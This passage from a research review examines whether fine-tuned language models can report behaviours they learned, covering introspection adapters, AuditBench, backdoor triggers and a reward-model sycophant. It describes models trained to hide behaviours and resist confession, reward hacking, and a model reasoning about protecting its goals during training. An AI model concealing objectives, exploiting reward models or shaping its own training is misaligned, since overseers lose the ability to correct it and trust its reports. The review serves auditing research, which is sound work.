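where 256 is a fixed scaling factor. The input affects only the number a·x, so the adapter can push the activations along b by varying amounts, but not in any other direction. The researchers then replaced the adapter with a constant vector, which adds the same thing whatever the input. The table gives the share of answers that described the behaviour correctly.

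| What the researchers added | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Constant vector extracted from an adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Constant vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, an earlier paper by Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), suggests why so little is enough. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with rank-64 adapters, which could have changed the activations in up to 64 directions. They recorded what an adapter added to the activations at 20 token positions in a training example and at 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these additions lay along a single line, so fine-tuning had in effect produced a steering vector.

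Their explanation of behavioural self-awareness goes roughly like this:

1. The original model already has an internal direction for a general concept such as risk, and uses it in many tasks.
2. Fine-tuning rewards risky choices, and pushing the activations along that direction makes all of them more likely.
3. The adapter pushes in the same direction on other prompts too, including ones that have nothing to do with lotteries.
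4. When someone asks whether the model prefers risk or safety, the push favours the answer "risk", just as it favours the risky lottery.

Wang and colleagues call this a "fuzzy hypothesis", but they have some direct evidence for it. The words that the vector from a safety-trained model promoted most included "cautious" and terms for "reduce" in several languages. Vectors trained from scratch also led the model to describe its attitude to risk correctly.

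The explanation also shows how a model could learn a behaviour without being able to report it. Suppose the sum of two numbers in the activations determines how strongly the model favours risky options, while the first number alone determines how strongly it favours calling itself risky. Adding 4 to the first number raises both tendencies by 4, while adding 4 to the second raises only the preference for risky options, by the same amount. The training examples contain only choices, so they reward both changes equally. If Wang and colleagues are right, training often produces something like the first change because the model already has a general concept of risk.

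On this account, the model's choice and its description have the same cause. Plunkett and colleagues suggested something similar might be true of the risk-seeking models. The account doesn't settle whether the model has access to its rule in any stronger sense.

Bozoukov and colleagues also trained one copy of a model on risk and another on insecure code, and found that the resulting vectors were nearly at right angles. Only 18–22% of answers about code were correct with the risk vectors, and only 10–11% of answers about risk were correct with the code vectors. They conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain, and suggest that models may adopt separate "self-aware personas". I draw a weaker conclusion, because vectors for "risky" and "insecure" should differ anyway. The model could still use the same mechanism to turn either one into an answer, and that mechanism could be in weights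 that fine-tuning didn't change.

### A rule in the wrong layers

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied how models that can report their rules differ from those that can't. Using Qwen3 models of several sizes, they repeated Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, in which a model learns the preferences of 100 characters from the characters' choices.

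The researchers compared two stages in the training of the largest model, which has 64 layers. At the earlier stage, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those it used. At the later stage, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to make good choices long before it could report accurately what they depended on. The smaller models also learned to choose well, but none became good at reporting under the same training. For two of them, the reported weights correlated negatively with those they used, which the researchers could not explain.

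To see where the model stored its preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter one layer after another. The effect appeared five or six layers earlier in the network in the later version of the model than in the earlier version. They suggest that the original model already has mechanisms for putting information into words, which can use a learned preference only if it appears early enough in the network.

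They tested this on a 40-layer model that could not report its preferences after ordinary fine-tuning. When they let training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model's reports became much more accurate. This is better evidence than the comparison of the two stages, because the researchers controlled which layers could store the preferences. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that models with adapters in every layer were almost unable to describe a function such as 3x + 2 after training on its inputs and outputs, but models with an adapter in only one early layer often could.

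Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of small adapters, one in each pair for the earlier version of the large model and one for the later version. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the models that reported well, layer 38 mattered most for both tasks. In the others, layer 38 mattered most for reporting but layer 49 mattered most for choosing. Information that first appears at layer 49 can't affect layer 38 at the same token position, so such a model could fail to report its preferences without hiding anything. But the two groups overlapped considerably, so the method can't be used to tell reliably whether any one model is reporting accurately.

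The large model did better at the earlier stages of training when it could reason in writing before it answered. Perhaps it worked out which option it would choose and drew conclusions from that. Anything the model writes goes back into the first layer, so writing would give the early layers information that only the late layers had.

### Behaviours behind a trigger

Wang and colleagues also trained a model to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model learned this almost perfectly but was worse than the original model at answering questions about whether it had such a trigger. More surprisingly, a constant vector could produce the same conditional behaviour.

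The attention step may explain this. At the last token of the prompt, the model computes a query q from its activations h by multiplying them by a matrix Q. It compares q with a key kᵢ for each earlier token, and the larger q·kᵢ is, the more information it copies from that token. Adding a constant vector u changes each comparison by

(Qu)·kᵢ

If this is large only for the trigger's key, the vector makes the model copy information from the trigger when the trigger is present and has little effect otherwise. When Wang and colleagues restored the original queries throughout the network, the trigger stopped working, which they describe as preliminary evidence.

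They do not explain why the model failed to report the behaviour, but their account suggests a reason. The vector may only make the model look for something that the trigger supplies, without carrying the concept of risk. A question about the model's habits doesn't contain the trigger, so nothing pushes the answer towards "risky". This can't be the full explanation, since Betley and colleagues got better results on the same task. Another possible reason, proposed by Kutsyk and Zieliński, is that training a model to be a good assistant leaves it with stock answers about being helpful and harmless, which override whatever it learned later.

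Naming the trigger is harder still. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes five models with different triggered behaviours. Before special training, none of them could suggest a trigger that worked. A model may respond to a string of characters without being able to produce it.

### Rules shown and rules stated

The cheapest-home model learned its rule from examples that never stated it. A developer could also train a model on documents that state the rule. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used both methods to build a set of models for testing ways of finding hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

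They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. To teach a behaviour by example, they used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed it and 3,000 ordinary ones. To teach it through documents, they used 40,000 texts about imaginary evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess. One method used only examples in which the model gave nothing away, and the other, called KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of discouraging confession.

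A confession here means that the model states its actual behaviour in response to a prompt that has nothing to do with that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report these rates:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Before training against confession | After KTO |
|---|---|---|
| From examples | about 9% | about 1% |
| From documents | about 51% | about 2% |

They call the 9% a surprising demonstration of introspection. It is far below the 100% that Bozoukov and colleagues found for risk, but their questions were about the behaviour and often included the right answer as an option, whereas the AuditBench prompts gave no hint of what the behaviour was. The rate is closer to what Shenoy and colleagues found when they questioned their models without help. It seems that models can often recognise a description of a learned behaviour but volunteer one much less often.

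The 51% is not behavioural self-awareness in the strict sense, because the documents described the behaviour in words and the model could be recalling a fact about PRISM-4. The documents also taught the models to act on that fact. Models trained on documents stating the rule therefore followed it and, about half the time, reported it, while models trained on examples of the rule also followed it but only occasionally reported it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because there were many more documents than examples, and the prompts told the model that it was PRISM-4, the name used in the documents. Even so, it suggests that auditors should expect models to be much worse at reporting rules they learned only from examples.

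After the training against confession, all 56 models still showed their behaviours more than the original Llama model did. Training a model never to say anything bad about itself could therefore stop it from reporting a behaviour without removing the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues also built an automated investigator that questions the models and makes up to ten guesses about each one. Using ordinary conversation, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. It did better with tools that made the models write something other than an assistant's answer, such as the user's next message. One model, which had learned by example to praise Anthropic's staff, wrote messages from users who said they worked there. The investigator identified this model's behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts after seeing these messages. The initial training had scored only the assistant's side of the conversations,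 but the model had still learned something about who the users were. It could use this information when writing a conversation, but would rarely have mentioned it if asked about itself.

### Accurate and inaccurate self-descriptions

If a model's description of itself depends on what the model has learned, that description should change when further training changes the model. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, which made the models broadly harmful. They then retrained the models on the correct answers. At each stage, they scored the models' harmfulness from 0 to 1 and asked the models to rate themselves.

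After training on the wrong answers, the models averaged 0.71 for harmfulness and rated themselves at 0.62. After retraining on the correct ones, their harmfulness fell to 0.43 and their self-rating to 0.14. The two scores aren't on the same scale, because the researchers counted only the worst of ten responses for harmfulness. But in the two smaller models, the self-ratings dropped after retraining while harmfulness stayed well above its original level, so anyone relying on those self-ratings would have overestimated how well the retraining worked.

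Vaugrante and colleagues see the results as evidence of behavioural self-awareness, but the trivia models' results have a simpler explanation. A model that has learned to give wrong answers should also answer wrongly when asked whether it is harmless or harmful. The original model would say "harmless", so the wrong answer is "harmful". Retraining the model to answer correctly would restore "harmless", however it behaved in other conversations. This explanation doesn't apply to the models that the researchers trained on insecure code, which also rated themselves as more harmful than before, though less so than the trivia models did. The code models are therefore better evidence that self-ratings follow behaviour.

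Models can also give a false account of how they do something they do well. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum, while another works out that its last digit must be 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

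Claude probably learned that explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic. It learned to add by getting sums right, and its training didn't require the explanation to match the method. Similarly, when the cheapest-home model says it recommended a flat for the short commute, it may be repeating the kind of reason people give.

Models may still be able to report their goals. The addition example concerns the steps of a calculation, and a person who always buys the cheapest home could know that she does without knowing how her brain compares prices. The example does show that a fluent, plausible explanation is poor evidence of what happened inside the model. A plausible answer can also be right without the model having any insight into itself. Atkinson and colleagues found that most of their models described their preferences better than chance even before fine-tuning, probably because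 common sense influenced both what they chose and what they said.

### Stated goals and pursued goals

A model working on a long task can also drift from the goal it was given, which raises the question of whether it will say so. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the most relevant experiments, they gave the model the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but told it to maximise profits first, until the fund reached $5 billion. It was then supposed to buy low-emission shares and sell the others.

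The researchers measured drift by comparing each model with a version of itself that had pursued the emissions goal from the start. For example, if that version put 80% of its budget into low-emission shares and the model put in only 60%, the model's drift score for purchases was 0.2. A second score measured the model's failure to sell high-emission shares. At the end, the researchers asked the model what goal it was generally following.

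The answers mostly matched the behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted and never stated a different goal in 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted the most, and when it was also given emails and news articles encouraging it to pursue profits, it stated a different goal in a large majority of runs. The main exception was GPT-4o. After the longest profit phases, with no outside pressure, it drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku on both measures but was less likely to state a different goal.

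GPT-4o may have just repeated its instructions, which were still in its context. The models that described their drift also had the record of their trades in context, and could have inferred their goals from it as an outside observer would. Arike and colleagues did not study goals that come from training, and a model with such a goal may have no instruction to quote or record to consult.

### Talk of goals that nobody asked for

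Models sometimes discuss their goals without being asked. While reviewing Apollo Research's routine tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, Højmark and Newman (2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*) noticed that it occasionally reasoned about its own training, though nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models. For instance, it considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

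The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them, by behaving well in training so that training doesn't change them. Their best guess is that the habit developed from reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of example answers. OpenAI has seen elaborate reasoning of that kind in its own models, and says such reasoning can make it hard to tell even whether a model thinks it is in training.

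This is a different sort of evidence from a one-word answer about risk, because GLM-5.3 used a statement about what it wanted to be as a premise in deciding how to act. Cummins held that a system believes something only if it can use that belief as a premise. But the goal GLM-5.3 wrote about may not be the one training left in its weights. Researchers could test this by rewriting the reasoning to name a different goal, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether its actions change. If they didn't, something other than the stated goal would be producing them.

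## Training a model to report what it learned

Shenoy and colleagues' models correctly described their trained behaviours less than 10% of the time when asked without help. Because the researchers knew what each model had learned, they could use the models as examples and train them to report it. If a little of this training is enough, the models may have been close to reporting their behaviours all along. But the training may instead supply an ability they lacked.

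### Building an introspection adapter

An *introspection adapter* is a LoRA adapter that makes fine-tuned models describe what fine-tuning taught them. Training one requires many models with known behaviours, so Shenoy and colleagues built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, all from the same base model (Llama 3.3 70B in most experiments). The cheapest-home model is one of 98 that follow a simple rule. Others mention tidal pools whatever the topic, or introduce errors only when asked to fix spelling.

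Next, they trained a single adapter across these models. Suppose fine-tuning added the correction BᵢAᵢ to a weight matrix W in model i. With the introspection adapter attached, the matrix becomes

W′ = W + BᵢAᵢ + BA

The researchers freeze W and BᵢAᵢ and train only B and A, which are the same for every model. Each training example has a question x, such as whether the model does anything unusual on certain prompts, and an answer y that describes model i's behaviour in the first person. Training lowers the loss

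L = −E[log P(y | x, model i with the adapter)]

where E is the average over all the models, questions and answers. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that the model changes from one example to the next. An adapter could do well by learning to recognise the training models and recite their descriptions, so the researchers tested it on models they had left out.

A last stage was meant to reduce false reports. The researchers collected answers from models they had held back, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. They then paired a good answer y⁺, which scored at least 7, with an answer y⁻ that scored at least two points lower. In some pairs, y⁺ was the true description and y⁻ described another model's behaviour. They trained on the pairs with a standard method called direct preference optimisation, whose loss for one pair is

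−log σ(β[log(P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻))])

P₀ is an answer's probability before this stage, σ is the same function as in a probe, and β is a constant. The loss falls when y⁺ becomes more likely relative to y⁻.

### How accurate the reports were

The main test used AuditBench's 56 models, which had learned not to confess, and its automated investigator. The investigator makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. It succeeded in 59% of attempts with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with an activation oracle, the best of the tools that read a model's internals. The adapter's lead over the next-best tool is modest, and an auditor who doesn't know the answer still has to work out which of the ten guesses to believe.

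Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher but behaved normally in plain text. Nothing in the adapter's training resembled this. Another language model condensed the answers to 100 questions into five guesses, and one of them was right in 57.8% of runs. The right guess in one run was that the model follows instructions whether or not they are ethical. The guess listed above it, that the model plays down medical emergencies, was one of the adapter's common false reports. The models never mentioned the cipher, whose name had appeared only in users' messages during fine-tuning.

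On held-out behaviours from the same categories as the training examples, the share of correct answers rose with model size, from 37.7% for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% for one with 14 billion. Unaided reports did not improve with size. The larger models may have contained more information to report, or the adapter may have had more capabilities to draw on.

These percentages depend on lenient grading. For a model that gives very long answers, "I have issues with response length" counts as correct, although a model whose answers are too short could say the same. By that standard, "I focus too much on price" might pass as a description of the cheapest-home model, but it would equally fit a model that buys the most expensive home. Some questions also rule out most possible answers in advance by describing a type of task and asking which heuristics the model uses for it.

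### Behaviours unlike the training examples

The introspection adapter extends *diff interpretation tuning*, an earlier method by Goel and colleagues. Both use the same kind of loss, but each of the earlier adapters learned to answer only one question. One of them scored 4.76 out of 5 at naming topics hidden behind a numerical code.

Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to recover news headlines. They fine-tuned each model on 100 stories that expanded on a single headline without stating it. When asked what headline it had learned from, a model with this adapter scored 4.22, where 1 is the lowest possible score. Each adapter had learned to report only one kind of fact. When the researchers swapped them, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics.

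The researchers also trained an adapter to name the three-digit code that revealed a hidden topic, but it got none of 100 right in any of the five models, which is no better than guessing. They suspect that recovering a trigger is harder than recovering a behaviour because a model can recognise the right code without being able to reverse that process to produce it.

Shenoy and colleagues got better results partly by training on more varied behaviours. With a 14-billion-weight model, adapters correctly described 20.5% of held-out behaviours when trained on one category and 64.4% when trained on seven. On AuditBench, however, the share rose only from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, and more categories did not raise it further. So at this model size, the adapters succeeded mostly on behaviours similar to those they were trained on.

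The adapter may also fail for trivial reasons. In one comparison by Kutsyk and Zieliński, a model that inserts French phrases described this behaviour in response to all 100 prompts when the adapter was applied. Another copy, taught the same behaviour with different LoRA settings, described it in response to only 10 of 100. A model that switches entirely to French did not describe its behaviour in response to any prompt.

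### Behaviours that were there from the start

In all these tests, fine-tuning had added the behaviour to a base model that the adapter already fitted. Auditors also want to know about goals that a model acquired in its main training, where there is no earlier version without the goal for comparison.

To test this, Shenoy and colleagues used an AuditBench model as the base model. They fine-tuned copies of it to have other behaviours and trained an adapter to report those. Then they attached the adapter to the AuditBench model itself and asked about its behaviour. They tested two such models, one that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and one that fakes solutions to impossible programming problems. The models described these behaviours in 8% and 10% of answers. When fine-tuning added the same behaviours to an ordinary base model after the adapter's training, the rates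 were 22% and 26%.

The lower figures are more impressive than they look because the adapter's training, if anything, taught it to leave out the original behaviour. Every copy of the model used in that training had the behaviour, but the correct answer never mentioned it.

Without the adapter, the models never described these behaviours. But the adapter produces many false reports, especially on the base model, so the right baseline is how often the same adapter attributes the behaviour to a model that doesn't have it. An adapter trained on many harmful behaviours might well report by chance that a model cheats at programming, though it is unlikely to report by chance that a model favours Anthropic's researchers.

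### Whether the information was already there

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out an ability that the models already had. Their main evidence is that small changes to a model are enough to improve its descriptions. On a 14-billion-weight model, a rank-one adapter in a single layer did 68.9% as well as a rank-16 adapter in every layer. Even adding a constant vector at one layer produced 2.38 times as many correct descriptions as the model gave unaided.

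Suppose, for example, that two numbers in a model's activations show how active the concepts of price and size are while it answers a question about itself. They are (3, 0) in the cheapest-home model and (0, 3) in a model that always buys the largest home. A concept appears in a model's answer only if its number is above 5, so neither answer mentions price or size. Adding the same vector, (4, 4), to both gives (7, 4) and (4, 7). The cheapest-home model's answer now mentions price, and the other model's answer mentions size.

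The vector contains no information that distinguishes one model from another. It works because each model already has the right concept active in a form it can put into words. Suppose instead that fine-tuning stored the preference for cheap homes in a third number, which the model uses to choose homes but not to describe itself. Any constant vector that made this model mention price would make every other model mention it too.

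A rank-one adapter is less decisive evidence, because the amount it adds varies with the input. It could read the third number and add the result to the number for price, a translation the model could not make itself. But the adapter can add along only one direction, so it could hardly do this separately for hundreds of behaviours, and the model must do most of the translation.

The position of the adapter also supports this account. Single-layer adapters worked best around the middle of the network and worse in later layers. This makes more sense if the adapter puts the model into a state in which its later layers report the behaviour, since an adapter that put the behaviour into words itself should work well in late layers.

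I think this is good evidence about some behaviours, but it doesn't cover all of the adapter's success. Few answers were correct without the constant vector, so even 2.38 times as many probably left most behaviours unreported. The larger adapters did better, perhaps partly because they translated information that the models could not express.

### Training a model to admit things

A model may also fail to report a goal because it is unwilling. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) addressed this problem with *self-report fine-tuning*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the assistant answers a factual question, correctly in half and wrongly in the rest. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant answers honestly.

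The researchers tested the model on longer tasks in which its instructions gave it a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective secret. In one, it tutored the user while trying to get them to receive a suspicious link. Afterwards, they asked it whether it had a hidden objective. They measured the results with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of its admissions that were true and recall is the share of hidden objectives it admitted to. The original model never admitted to one, so it scored 0. After self-report fine-tuning, the score was 0.98. Further questions brought out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model.

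The training examples did not mention objectives, so they could not have taught the model how to find one inside itself. Honesty about its beliefs seems to have carried over instead. In one variation, Li and colleagues used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to call its answers false, which was accurate but contradicted its beliefs, mostly removed the effect. Much of the effect remained when they trained it to say what it believed about those answers, even though this was inaccurate.

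Some of the confessions may have come from a general drop in obedience. After the training, the model followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones in 61% of cases, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, but in their tests a model had to break its instructions to confess.

The hidden objectives were in the prompt, where the model could read them. Li and colleagues point out that a model trained through examples might pursue an objective without being able to put it into words, so their method might have no effect on the cheapest-home model. This limitation also makes the method useful for diagnosis, because if honesty training alone got the model to state its rule, that would be good evidence that the model had access to the rule and had been withholding it.

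### An adapter made for one model

Shenoy and colleagues train one adapter on hundreds of models, whereas Kutsyk and Zieliński train a new one for each model they want to audit, using the data that model was fine-tuned on. Kutsyk and Zieliński call theirs the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR).

They first find a direction v that is supposed to stand for the learned behaviour. They compute it like a steering vector, by subtracting the model's average activation on ordinary prompts from its average on its own training prompts. They then train the adapter to keep v active while the model answers questions about itself. But this can make the model perform the behaviour when it should be describing it, for instance by answering in French. They therefore find a second direction, s, by comparing answers that mention a style of writing with answers written in that style. The full loss is

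L = L_text + max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v)) + 10 × max(0, τ − cos(h, s))

L_text keeps the answers fluent. The next term penalises activations that don't point far enough towards v, and the last penalises those that fall below a threshold τ in the direction of plain description. Both activation terms are averages over several layers, and cos measures how closely two vectors point the same way.

Kutsyk and Zieliński compared SAR with the introspection adapter on seven models with hidden behaviours and one without. They asked each model 100 questions, repeating every question five times, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers was right.

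| | SAR | Introspection adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Average hit rate | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Share of all answers that described a false behaviour | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The hit rate makes both methods look more reliable than they are, because it counts a hit when at least one of five answers is right. If each answer independently had a 20% chance of being right, the hit rate would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Answers that named the right behaviour often included an invented trigger, such as a user greeting the model in Spanish.

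Some models, such as the false-trivia model, had learned more than their training data showed. An automated judge classed 420 of the false-trivia model's 500 answers with SAR as broad descriptions of the behaviour, such as a tendency to say things that aren't true. It classed none of the model's answers with the introspection adapter that way. But human raters who checked a sample of reports from several models agreed with only about 30% of the judge's "broad" labels, so SAR may go beyond the training data much less often than the judge's count suggests.

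SAR also gives the model more help than the other methods do. The training prompts differ from ordinary ones in subject as well as in the behaviour they produce. If every training prompt is about buying a home, v will partly represent homes, even in a model that has learned no rule about them. The researchers found, however, that reports appeared only once a model had acquired its behaviour, which counts against the idea that SAR merely repeats the data. A further check would be to compute v from one model and use it to train an adapter for another that had never learned the behaviour. If the second model made the same report, the information would have come from v.

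### Side effects that nobody intended

All these researchers chose the behaviours they wanted their models to report. But fine-tuning can also change a model in ways nobody planned. A company might train a model on customer-service conversations and weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied 213 fine-tuned models that others had released. They gave each model 1,523 prompts in 13 categories of harm, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. They compared each model's average score in each category with its base model's to determine whether fine-tuning had made it safer or riskier. They then trained adapters to make the models report these changes.

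They compared a standard introspection adapter with a new design. At each layer, the standard adapter receives only the layer's input x. The *delta-aware* adapter separately receives what the original weights produce, h₀ = Wx, and what fine-tuning adds, Δh = BᵢAᵢx. Its output is

h = h₀ + B[A₁ norm(h₀) ; A₂ norm(Δh)]

where norm rescales a vector and the semicolon joins two vectors into one. The adapter can therefore respond directly to what fine-tuning changed.

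The researchers also trained ordinary probes on the same models' activations. The table shows the average of their accuracy and a second measure that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. The first column shows the score for always giving the most common answer.

| Test | Most common answer | Model alone | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 39.5 | 12.9 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
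| Familiar models, new categories | 30.4 | 14.6 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
| New models, new categories | 33.7 | 14.9 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which would score about 25. On the hardest test, which combined new models with new categories, the standard adapter did barely better than always giving the same answer, and the delta-aware adapter did somewhat better. When the models were familiar, an adapter could partly succeed by remembering which ones had become riskier in other categories.

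Yoshida and colleagues conclude that these scores alone don't show a clear practical advantage over a probe. Adapters can also write descriptions of a change, and both kinds of adapter did this much better than the models alone. But if a probe can match an adapter's judgements, it is also less clear what the adapter's success shows about the model.

### Whether the adapter is only a translator

An introspection adapter might translate a rule from a model's weights into words even though the model itself has no access to the rule. It would then be like a scanner that reads a buyer's brain and prints "She always favours the lowest price." The printout could be right even if the buyer had no idea that she did this, and she could read it and draw conclusions from it just as anyone else could. If the adapter works this way, its success shows that the rule was encoded in the weights, but not that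 the model could report it.

Hewitt and Liang's worry about powerful probes supports this objection, since an adapter trained on hundreds of labelled models is at least as powerful as most probes. So does Goel and colleagues' failed swap, because an adapter that gave a model access to its own rules should have helped with headlines as well as topics. Independent evidence suggests that a model can contain information it cannot report. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes a study by Ferrara in which probes could detect that researchers had tampered with a model's activations, even though the model's own reports of the tampering were unreliable.

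*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a model introspects, in the strong sense, only if it meets two conditions. Its report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone, and it must come from a state that represents something about the model's other states. A model that classifies a film review as positive is reading its own activations, but this is not introspection. The paper also warns that fine-tuning a model to report on itself may give it only a mechanism for that one task.

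Goel and colleagues' adapters seem to meet the first condition, because every model got the same question, which contained no clue to the answer. Their results don't show that the adapters meet the second. Shenoy and colleagues say they don't claim that their adapters necessarily produce introspection, even in the weaker sense of a model knowing facts about itself that its training data doesn't reveal.

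Yoshida and colleagues investigated where the reports came from by copying activations between pairs of models, one that had become safer and one riskier, just before the model said which it was. The largest effects came from what the original weights produced in the late layers, and the adapter's own output there mattered less. However, the adapter had already altered the input to those layers, so the result doesn't settle whether the model made the judgement itself or the translation happened earlier.

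In a study by Atkinson and colleagues, some models' reports about their choices became accurate through training on the choices alone, so at least some models can gain access to a learned rule without a translator. The study also measured how far the same parts of an adapter were responsible for a model's choices and for its reports about them, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't, which suggests that accurate reports share a cause with the choices they describe. A shared cause doesn't by itself show that a model has access to its rule, because a scanner's printout would also share a cause with the buyer's choices.

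If every trained report counts as a translation, the objection would also rule out ordinary human self-reports. Children learn to say "I'm hungry" from adults who can see that they want food, much as an adapter learns from researchers who know what each model does. We still think children are reporting their own hunger, partly because hunger affects more than what they say. They can also plan around it or decide to wait.

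Researchers could look for something similar in the cheapest-home model. They could remove the adapter and ask the model to write instructions for a replacement that should make the same recommendations, or to predict how its clients would fare in a town where cheap homes flood every winter. If it did these things well without first working through sample choices, it would be using the rule and not just obeying it. If it could do them only after reading a report the adapter had produced, it would be in the same position as the buyer with her printout.

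## A model that reported its habits but not its objective

The cheapest-home model has only one rule to report. A model with dozens of habits that serve a single objective might describe some of the habits correctly without ever mentioning the objective. This happened with a copy of a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

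### Building the sycophant

Developers often train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a network called a reward model scores answers by how much people would probably like them. Reward models have flaws, and an assistant can learn to exploit those flaws instead of giving better answers.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that Marks and colleagues taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku about 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. The resulting model is known as the reward-model sycophant because it tries to get a high score from the reward model rather than help the user.

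Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the work on Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

1. They trained Llama on synthetic documents that described all 52 biases and cited a fictional Oxford study.
2. They trained it to exploit 46 of the biases. They held out five others and removed any example in which one of those five appeared or could have appeared.
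3. They trained it to hide what it was doing.

In the second stage, they sampled six answers to each prompt, four of them with an instruction to maximise the reward model's score. An answer earned a point for each bias it exploited that was relevant to the request. A hummus recipe with chocolate and "2.0 cups" of chickpeas, for example, might earn two points, and an ordinary recipe none. Direct preference optimisation then made the two best answers more likely relative to the two worst. The training examples left out the instruction and the model's written planning.

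In the third stage, Claude questioned the model in ways designed to make it confess, and further training favoured answers that revealed nothing. To produce such answers, the researchers told the model never to mention reward models and to give a harmless reason for any quirk a user noticed. After this training, the rate of confessions fell to nearly zero.

In one conversation, a user asked why the model gave a probability both as a percentage and as odds. Before the third stage, the model attributed this to a bias in reward models. Afterwards, it still acknowledged the habit without connecting it to reward models, and said that it found the format helpful.

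### One cause or many habits

The five held-out biases test whether the model has many separate habits or one inner cause behind them. Let bᵢ be 1 if the model has learned that reward models like behaviour i, and 0 if it hasn't. Suppose its tendency towards that behaviour is

sᵢ = kᵢ + a·bᵢ

where kᵢ is a separate habit and a is a general tendency to do what reward models like. Training on 46 behaviours could raise their 46 values of k, or it could raise a. Both would make the 46 behaviours more common. But only a higher a would also make the held-out behaviours more common, since the model had read about those but never earned a point for them. In Davies's terms, a would be a common causal factor.

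Sheshadri and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for each of five trained biases and five held-out ones. The second stage of training made the model exploit both kinds more often, which is good evidence that it had not just learned a collection of separate habits. The test could have gone the other way, and it did when they instead fine-tuned the model on the high-scoring answers alone. The model then exploited the trained biases more, but the held-out ones less, than it had after training on the documents. The researchers suspect that errors in filtering the examples contributed to this.

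"Do what reward models like" and "do what the documents described" both predict that the model will exploit the held-out biases, so those biases do not show what the common cause responds to. To help separate the two, the researchers showed the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, and attributed the preference either to a reward model or to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model that aims for high scores should adopt the preference more readily when it is attributed to a reward model.

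Over training, the difference between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points for the Haiku model but only slightly for the Llama model, whose confidence intervals largely overlapped. There is therefore less evidence that the Llama model, which later researchers asked to describe itself, has an objective specifically about reward models.

### The blind audit

Marks and colleagues gave the original model to four teams that did not know its objective. Three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. According to VentureBeat, the fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

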